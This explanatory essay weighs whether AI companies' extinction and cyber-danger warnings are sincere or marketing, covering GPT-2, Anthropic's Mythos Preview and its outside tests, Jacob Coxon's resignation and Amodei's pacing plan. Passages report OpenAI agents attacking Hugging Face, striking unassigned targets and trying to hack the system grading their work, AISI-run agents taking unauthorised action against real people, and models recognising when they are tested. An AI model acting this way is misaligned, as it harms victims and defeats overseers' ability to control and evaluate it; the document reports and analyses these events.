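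The company's stated reason was that people might use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language on a large scale, such as misleading news articles and spam. It didn't mention extinction. It called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure", said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could build their own copy. Three of the seven people who signed the announcement, Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic.

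According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), academics reacted mostly with hostility, and some accused OpenAI of courting publicity. The digital-rights group EFF said that, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model, it should not have hinted at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to release the model, attributes the phrase "too dangerous to release" to the media coverage. The Gradient also ran a defence of the decision, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that text was easier to fake than ever at a time when people relied more heavily than before on social media for the truth.

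OpenAI released the model in stages: a version about a quarter of the full size in May 2019, one about half the size in August, and the whole model in November. Between releases, it watched how people used the smaller versions and let selected partners study the larger ones. Five other groups had reproduced the full model by August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter's summary of OpenAI's progress report. Waiting longer would therefore have done little to stop a determined spammer.

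In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". One group of partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version that anyone could already download. Releasing the full model therefore seemed to add little risk.

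In *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the Straits Times columnist Parmy Olson writes that OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 and nothing happened except that people became more curious about the company. OpenAI's report only partly supports her, because the company published it on the day it released the full model. Its finding about misuse therefore covered the smaller versions and perhaps other groups' copies. Still, the fear looks exaggerated for a model that usually needed several attempts to write one good passage. OpenAI also thought misuse would become more likely as such models grew more reliable and coherent, which was a better reason to worry about GPT-2's successors than about GPT-2.

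OpenAI had no product on sale in February 2019, but it needed staff and money. It ended the announcement by inviting people to apply for jobs, and five months later Microsoft invested $1 billion. The publicity may have helped, though a model that wrote so much better than its predecessors would probably have interested Microsoft even without the warning.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

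Anthropic's warning of 7 April 2026 was about computer security. *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

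Anthropic initially gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. The company did not plan to make the model generally available, but it hoped eventually to offer models of this class widely, with safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs.

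Outsiders could check very little of this in April. In Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so describing them would have helped attackers. For some flaws, they published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company did not write or alter the document after publishing the hash.

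Carlini and colleagues also reported that security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. That is a good result, but Anthropic hired the reviewers and sent them the flaws it considered most severe, not a random sample. The estimate of thousands of serious flaws depends on the remaining reports being as accurate.

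Olson suspected the claims were marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but she admitted that they were hard to judge without access to the model. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says opinion was divided and governments wanted independent verification.

### What outside tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, had early access to Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested whether it could take over a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with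 16 for Anthropic's previous best model. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment.

The simulated networks had nobody defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Journalists emphasized different parts of the report. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* led with the completed attack, while Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, led with what AISI could not determine and thought the question was still open. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), thought the tests backed up Anthropic. The tests did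 support Anthropic's claims about attacks, but they showed less about whether the model could find unknown flaws in software that experts had studied for decades.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. The version AISI tested in April had finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. Completing the second simulation, which no earlier model had done, is better evidence of improvement.

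Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 without causing a catastrophe. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that they were often comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. The partners' version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On that trend, some model would have matched Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws by about November 2026. Anthropic had not claimed a long lead. It had warned that such abilities would soon spread, and gave defenders a head start for that reason.

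The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also spending far more on the search, partly because Anthropic was paying for it, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw that someone else has found may be easier than finding it.

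Several partners were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kind of flaw. Amazon's cloud division thought it better than earlier models, but Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. It judged the model much better than earlier ones at exploiting flaws and perhaps modestly better at finding them, with fewer false alarms. During security tests in the summer of 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems and agents run by AISI took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, so AI systems can evidently do such things outside simulations.

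Anthropic's warning has held up much better than OpenAI's from 2019. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic opened its most capable models, including a successor called Mythos 5.1, to qualifying security professionals through three levels of access. The company had offered the technology to selected customers all along, widening the group over six months, and had planned from the beginning to charge them.

### Why a frightening product might sell

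Critics argue that a company advertises its product when it warns people about it, because danger implies power, and customers want powerful technology and investors want to own it. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave critics the word "criti-hype" for this. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour quotes Vinsel's definition of it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype." The definition also covers outside critics who have nothing to sell but repeat a company's boasts as warnings. A page for a Vice podcast with Vinsel suggests that people tell stories of AI firing nuclear weapons "when they're selling something".

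Seymour wrote his essay in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger had spoken publicly about extinction. He writes that he has no doubt they believe what they say. In his account, the fear also serves the companies by justifying the race, since if AI might kill everyone, careful people had better build it before careless ones do. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of the essay, adds his version of the distraction argument, that unfounded threats divert opposition and regulation from low pay, data centres and fraud.

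AI companies have taken in hundreds of billions of dollars without yet proving that their business works. The media scholar Michael Serazio argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that only an extraordinarily powerful technology could justify such sums. He jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. He thinks warnings can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it. Olson points to psychological studies going back to the 1940s, which found that speakers can be more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially to educated or sceptical listeners. But the effect depends on how serious the weakness is. A seller who admits a minor flaw may gain a customer's trust, but admitting a 10% chance of mass death would probably lose the sale.

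The argument's first step, from danger to power, works much better for warnings about Mythos Preview than for warnings of extinction. Nerve gas is dangerous, but hardly any business wants to buy it. Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws is both dangerous and useful, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it. In AISI's tests, the model did better the more computing AISI paid for. Willison cites Drew Breunig's conclusion from those tests that, to secure a system, its owner would have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Anyone who accepts that conclusion has a direct reason to buy from Anthropic.

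A bank gets nothing comparable from hearing that AI might end humanity, but investors might get something from it, because a system able to overpower humanity could presumably also do much of the world's paid work. The argument that extinction warnings are a sales pitch is therefore mainly about raising capital, and perhaps about recruiting people who want to work on something momentous.

Seymour's claim that the threats divert regulation also depends on the threats being unfounded. The sales-pitch argument can't show that they are, but he has a separate argument for it. A language model, he writes, is a fixed function with no goals of its own, so researchers who speak of its goals are only describing regularities in what it does. On this view, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they were doing what OpenAI had set them up to do by giving them tools and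 relaxing their restrictions, rather than rebelling.

Seymour may be right that people read too much intention into software, but software can do harm without intentions. A chess program beats people without wanting to win, and an attack hurts its victim just as much if the attacker has no inner life. To show that the danger is unfounded, Seymour would have to show that training can't produce systems that reliably act against their makers' wishes, which is an engineering question. *Jacobin* has also published the opposite view. Eight days before Seymour's essay, Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) called the existential risks real and argued that managing them would mean taking on the industry's concentrated power.

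### Which executives warn

Most of the executives in the 2024 Obsolete survey that Lovely compiled had played down the danger or avoided the subject. If fear reliably attracted capital, most heads of technology companies would have a reason to spread it.

| Executive | Company | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | xAI, Tesla | Has warned of extinction for over a decade |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence (2015); said he didn't expect extinction (2023) |
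| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Has said AI could cause extinction; published a long essay on its benefits (2024) |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | Said humanity could at some point lose control of the technology (2023) |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | Said he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving (2023) |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | Called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped (2018) |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Said the next year's work came nowhere near existential risks (2024) |
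| Tim Cook | Apple | Called for regulation but didn't answer a question about extinction (2023) |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Said he had never worried about the technology (2023) |

A single quotation can make these positions look more settled than they are. A reader's comment under the survey cites a February 2023 interview in which Nadella said that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened. People who say nothing in public may also believe the risk is real. Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly said in private that efforts to prevent extinction are "speciesist", because he sees superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution.

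Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, while Huang told people not to worry. A company can evidently attract capital without frightening anyone. But Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon already had large profits, and they sell chips or computing to AI developers, so they could gain from other companies' warnings without issuing any. The argument that warnings are a sales pitch applies better to start-ups that must persuade investors to pay for something unfinished, such as those of Musk, Altman and Amodei. Yann LeCun also runs a start-up but doesn't issue such warnings.

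In 2015 Altman said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Early in 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", according to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*. That November he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay about the future didn't mention extinction. If he had been using warnings to raise money, they should have become more frequent, because OpenAI needed more money every year. Lovely thinks pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators made both Altman and Amodei sound more cheerful.

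The pattern did not last. Altman and Amodei both gave grave warnings to the UN Security Council in September 2026, when their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. On its own, that timing better fits the argument that the warnings are a sales pitch. But AI had also become far more capable since 2024, which could have made a sincere person more worried.

### Fears older than the products

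Supporters of the warnings also reply that people feared AI before companies had any to sell. The AI researcher David Krueger told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that it was "demonstrably false" to call the warnings a corporate publicity stunt, because the concerns are decades older than OpenAI and Anthropic. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he describes the companies' leaders as desperate people who would like someone to stop the race but don't believe anyone can. He also says they want to make a lot of money and may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

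O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, recalls spending months among people who feared AI just over a decade ago, when it had little presence in everyday life. The Irish writer Mark O'Connell found their ideas fascinating but unconvincing, and he had no doubt that they believed them. His account of their sincerity is useful because he didn't share their fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were already issuing warnings then. In If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they say they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI was founded that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger.

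This disproves the idea that companies invented the fear to sell chatbots. Companies could still use it to raise money, though, because OpenAI's founders needed money before they had a product. According to Seymour, they used the fear to help justify founding OpenAI to compete with DeepMind, and early backers such as Musk repeated it constantly. Altman had a financial interest in new technology companies in 2015, and his remark about great companies could be read as describing an investment opportunity. The sincerity of academics such as Nick Bostrom, who had no AI to sell, doesn't show that executives were sincere.

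Krueger's "demonstrably false" is therefore too strong. He can show that the fear is old and that many people hold it sincerely, but given his concession about exaggeration, companies could still be using that fear to their advantage.

### What the warnings cost

A warning can also lose a company public support. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) reports a Pew poll in which 16% of Americans expected AI to be good for society, 40% expected it to be bad, 31% expected it to be equally good and bad, and 13% were unsure. Serazio calls AI deeply unpopular. People also dislike AI for other reasons, including data centres and layoffs, so the poll can't show how much of the hostility comes from warnings. But it suggests that years of hearing how powerful AI is have not made the public like it.

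The computer scientist Cal Newport took the September 2026 statements by staff at the American company Anthropic at face value and was appalled. He understood them to be saying that they were building a weapon of mass destruction, probably couldn't prevent an accident, and had no interest in stopping. If the statements were meant as advertising, they worked badly on him. Warnings also bring calls for regulation, which most of the industry has fought, contrary to the regulatory-capture argument.

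These costs don't refute the sales-pitch argument, because the people who punish a company for its warnings may not be the ones who fund it. A warning that loses a million admirers could still benefit the company if it helps win one investor with $10 billion. An executive might also intend a warning as a sales pitch and wrongly expect the gains to exceed the costs.

### Telling sincerity from advantage

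A warning from a speaker who profits from it is weak evidence, but not worthless. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. If a company that gains nothing from warnings would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, its warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 69%. If a company that benefits from the publicity would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones, its warning should raise the estimate only to about 27%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why an independent test can matter more than any judgement of the company's character.

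One way to help separate belief from advantage is to compare what executives say in public with what they say in private. If the fear were mainly for show, they should sound calmer when no customer or investor is listening. An employee of a leading AI company told Obsolete that the concern was usually genuine, having discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant" in very private settings. Coxon, who denied that his own warning was marketing, also said that executives express more fear in private. Both are insiders, and outsiders can't easily check their accounts. Emails disclosed in a lawsuit would be better evidence, since their writers presumably didn't expect the public to read them.

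The audience for a warning matters too. According to If Anyone Builds It, Altman listed privacy, disinformation and economic effects among possible concerns when he testified to Congress in 2023, but did not repeat his 2015 warning about humanity's existence. That omission doesn't fit the idea that he was using the fear of extinction to win favourable rules. Serazio's own research on advertising also counts against the argument that the warnings are a sales pitch. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In his examples, AI organises a book club and writes a child's fan letter. Advertisers seem to think reassurance sells AI to the public better than fear does, though investors may respond differently.

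Researchers could test whether warnings attract investment by showing professional investors two descriptions of the same company, one with a warning from its founder and one without, and asking how much they would invest. If the warning made no difference or lowered the amounts, the argument that warnings are a sales pitch would lose its main support. If it raised them, warnings would help the company raise money, but the founder might still be sincere.

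A company's sacrifices are also evidence that its warning is sincere, provided that an insincere company would not make them too. Anthropic turned away customers who would have paid for Mythos Preview, and it promised $100 million in free use. The sacrifice was smaller than it looks, because free use costs the provider less than the list price and can win paying customers later. Marketing would be a much weaker explanation if a company held back a model for a year while a rival sold an equally capable one, or halted work on a more capable model just before a share sale.

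Share sales will provide some evidence, because American law makes companies liable for misleading statements in a prospectus. OpenAI and Anthropic will have to decide how to describe to investors a danger that their leaders have described to the public. A vague sentence about catastrophic risk would reveal little, since lawyers routinely list even unlikely dangers. But if a company's leaders had publicly called extinction a serious possibility and its prospectus treated it as remote, the company would have to explain the difference.

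None of these tests can sort executives neatly into believers and salesmen, because believing that AI will be very powerful is a reason both to fear it and to invest in it. Lovely describes the founders of AI companies as people who expected AI to have almost boundless benefits and dangers. Investors who share that view will fund such founders, while founders who think AI is an ordinary product may find it harder to raise billions. In time, sincere people who also profit from their warnings could come to run many of the leading companies without anyone having planned a campaign. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview may have been a sincere warning that Anthropic also stood to profit from, since it was largely accurate and gave the companies it frightened a reason to buy the model.

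## The resignation and the call to slow down in September 2026

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, counted more than 115 million views of the announcement by the next evening, and the total later passed 170 million.

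On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that OpenAI's internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could lead to recursive self-improvement. RMF24's Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* adds that he called for a coordinated slowdown and for governments to step in. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

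Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon 83 minutes after the thread appeared, according to amuse's *Follow the Power*. Some reports date the reply to 9 September, probably because it was already Wednesday in Europe. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reports that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He added that the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

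Some of this became harsher when it was retold. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, wrote that Anthropic was not on a path to finding a plan, a stronger claim than "not clearly on track". Financial Express pointed out that the 10% was Hubinger's own estimate, not the company's.

### What Coxon disclosed and what he predicted

Coxon mostly disclosed how his colleagues talk. Many reports called him a whistleblower, although he exposed no hidden accident and published no documents. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He also said "No, not yet" when WIRED asked whether the company was cutting corners, according to amuse.

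| What Coxon said | Kind of claim | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and senior researchers express fear privately but soften it for the press | Testimony | Internal messages; other employees' accounts |
| Colleagues at Anthropic call the next year or two "crunch time for humanity" | Testimony | The same |
| Models know when people are testing them | Observation | Independent tests |
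| The builders of AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Testimony about a belief | An anonymous survey of staff |
| Things could be out of control by the end of 2027 | Dated prediction | Events, though "could" leaves a way out |
| Neither company acts responsibly | Judgement | Depends on the standard |

The most quoted sentence in the thread, about AI killing us all by the end of the decade, is therefore a statement about what other people think. It could be true even if those people are wrong. Hubinger confirmed that it was true of him, but over a longer period. paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that other colleagues called the thread "broadly accurate" and that Amodei agreed with Coxon "much more than" he disagreed. This is good corroboration, since most of these people still worked for the company Coxon was criticising. But employees who thought he was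 exaggerating had less reason to post about it, and Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. An anonymous survey would show how widely his colleagues share the fear.

His predictions were more careful in interviews than in the thread. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him telling CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models can hack and damage infrastructure but can't outsmart humanity. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He told the Wall Street Journal that "things could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. Anyone checking that prediction at the start of 2028 should therefore look for a loss of control over self-improving systems rather than for deaths.

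Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused OpenAI of taking the dangers less seriously than Anthropic did, which was unlikely to raise the price of those shares.

### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. Since roughly the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the July attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work.

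He worried that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm with similar aims but greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He warned only that agents could be capable of such an attack, so a year without one would not refute him. Researchers could test for this capability on a simulated network, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview.

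His plan has three steps. First, every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could inspect training as well as finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which doesn't slow development by itself. Embedded evaluators can tell the public whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but the company has to make that promise first. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

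Amodei also said he had rejected a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He argued that researchers can now learn so much from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is reasonable for laboratory research but weaker for institutions, because evaluators, common standards and agreements with China all take years to set up. The people who signed the pause letter can fairly say that 2023 would have been a good time to start.

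Amodei and Coxon still disagreed about what to do. Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and that a private company should not be taking this gamble. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts rather than argues that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence lends that complaint some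 support.

Other executives responded to the September essay within days. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

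Musk soon qualified his support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research itself was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do very little about Amodei's first concern, because AI systems help to build their successors inside the company whether or not the public can use them.

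Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang argued against a broad slowdown and preferred safeguards that let development continue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg pointed to a model Meta had held back. The delay is evidence that a company can restrain itself without an agreement. But Coxon and Amodei argue that such restraint gets harder to sustain as competition gets closer, and Meta was not one of the two leaders.

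Altman also told Fortune that listing OpenAI on the stock market in 2026 would be inadvisable, mainly because of growing safety concerns. In its headline, Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, an Israeli report, credits Coxon's thread with the delay, but it concedes in the text that OpenAI may have been planning to wait anyway. Anthropic continued preparing for its own listing.

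### The reaction in Washington

By amuse's count, a US senator cited the thread within 15 hours and a governor within 16. Senators as different as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, took it up, and supporters of a bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used it to press for a vote. Sanders cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing on the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity", according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026).

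A week before Coxon resigned, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until Congress created a system of regulation. Coxon's thread gave them support from someone inside the industry for a policy they already favoured. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, also used it to argue that most technology workers don't resign over the possibility that their product could end humanity, and that politicians had to change the companies' incentives.

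President Trump refused to slow down. Asianet Newsable and Alberto both quote his reason as "whoever wins AI wins." Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) reports his answer to the demand for rules. Coxon and Trump described the same competition, but Coxon thought it made companies take risks they would otherwise avoid, while Trump thought it meant the United States had to keep going. Trump's argument would be sound if a country could win the race and keep control of what it had built, but Coxon and Hubinger doubted that anyone could.

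The Chinese state newspaper Global Times also rejected Amodei's proposal. In a passage Alberto quotes, it called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in his essay Amodei supported restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request to stay behind, and Amodei's third step depends on persuading Chinese officials otherwise.

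On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei wrote in November that the accord called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Auditors and board committees can find out that a company is moving recklessly, but none of the three measures limits how fast it may develop AI.

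Within three weeks of the thread, the heads of rival companies and President Trump, who opposed regulation, had signed a document about superintelligence. It fell far short of what Coxon had asked for and was close to what several of the companies had already offered to do. Trump signed it without accepting that the industry should slow down.

### Who spread the thread

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said on the All-In podcast that an organised network of advocates had spread the thread. He also asked what evidence Coxon had brought forward. That question is fair, as the table above shows, but it counts less against Coxon because he was mainly reporting what his colleagues believed.

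Several parts of the first claim are documented. Amuse, who supports Sacks, found that the Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon at 7:46 p.m. Eastern time, 18 minutes before he posted the thread. He had evidently briefed the newspaper in advance, as people often do when they want their resignation noticed. The first three accounts to share the thread with a comment did so within 15 minutes. They belonged to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which helped shape California's AI legislation.

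The funding is also documented. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropy associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended grants of $516,000 to Encode AI, $1.635 million to the AI Policy Institute and more than $2 million to the AI Futures Project. Wildeford's employer has a different name from the AI Policy Institute. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Amuse admits that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post. People who work full time on AI risk tend to follow one another and have funders in common, so they might well have shared a thread like this within minutes without being told to.

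On 24 September the news site Pirate Wires published better evidence of planning. It had obtained an email dated 9 September in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book an interview for Coxon, and two people told the site that the firm was working with him. Also on 9 September, the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". Coxon replied, "Not at all." He later told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it.

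If Pirate Wires' sources are right, his answer to Baier was at best misleading. The email shows only that he had help the day after the thread. RedState, a conservative site hostile to Coxon, also relays a claim that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to coincide with the resignation. This claim matters more than the email because it would mean the firm knew about the resignation beforehand, but it depends on Pirate Wires' reporting. The firm's client list is poor evidence of a single agenda, since DEY. has represented both Soares's co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky and, according to Asianet Newsable, Timnit Gebru, who regards talk of extinction as a distraction.

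Even a well-planned launch can't easily explain 170 million views. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that if a campaign could produce such numbers at will, the AI industry would have a better image. A stronger argument is that Kokotajlo's group and its allies had promoted stories, statements and resignations for years, and none had spread like this. Organisers may well have given the thread its first few thousand readers, but they had been just as keen on the earlier warnings, so something else must explain most of the difference.

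Opponents of regulation also organise publicity, and some pay for it. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid, over more than a year, to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts were not labelled as advertisements. The Midas Project, a critic of the industry, publishes Model Republic, which inferred most of the payments. Obsolete describes a WIRED report that a marketing agency offered $5,000 per TikTok video for messages about the threat from China. Obsolete also reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project connected Build American AI, an industry-backed group, to two X accounts on opposite sides of the argument, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The "John Doomer" account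 had posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before the attack on Altman's home.

### What "more than 10%" amounts to

Hubinger's estimate was for the next decade, to September 2036. Coxon had written about the end of the current decade, and writers soon confused the two periods. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) applies the 10% to "this decade", as does paddo. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the deadline as 2030.

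The mistake more than doubles the claimed risk. If the probability over n years is p and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n). The table uses 10%, the lowest figure consistent with what Hubinger said.

| How the 10% is spread | Risk in each year affected |
|---|---|
| Evenly over ten years | 1.05% |
| Nothing for two years, then evenly over eight | 1.3% |
| Nothing for five years, then evenly over five | 2.1% |
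| Evenly up to the end of 2030, as misreported | 2.4% |

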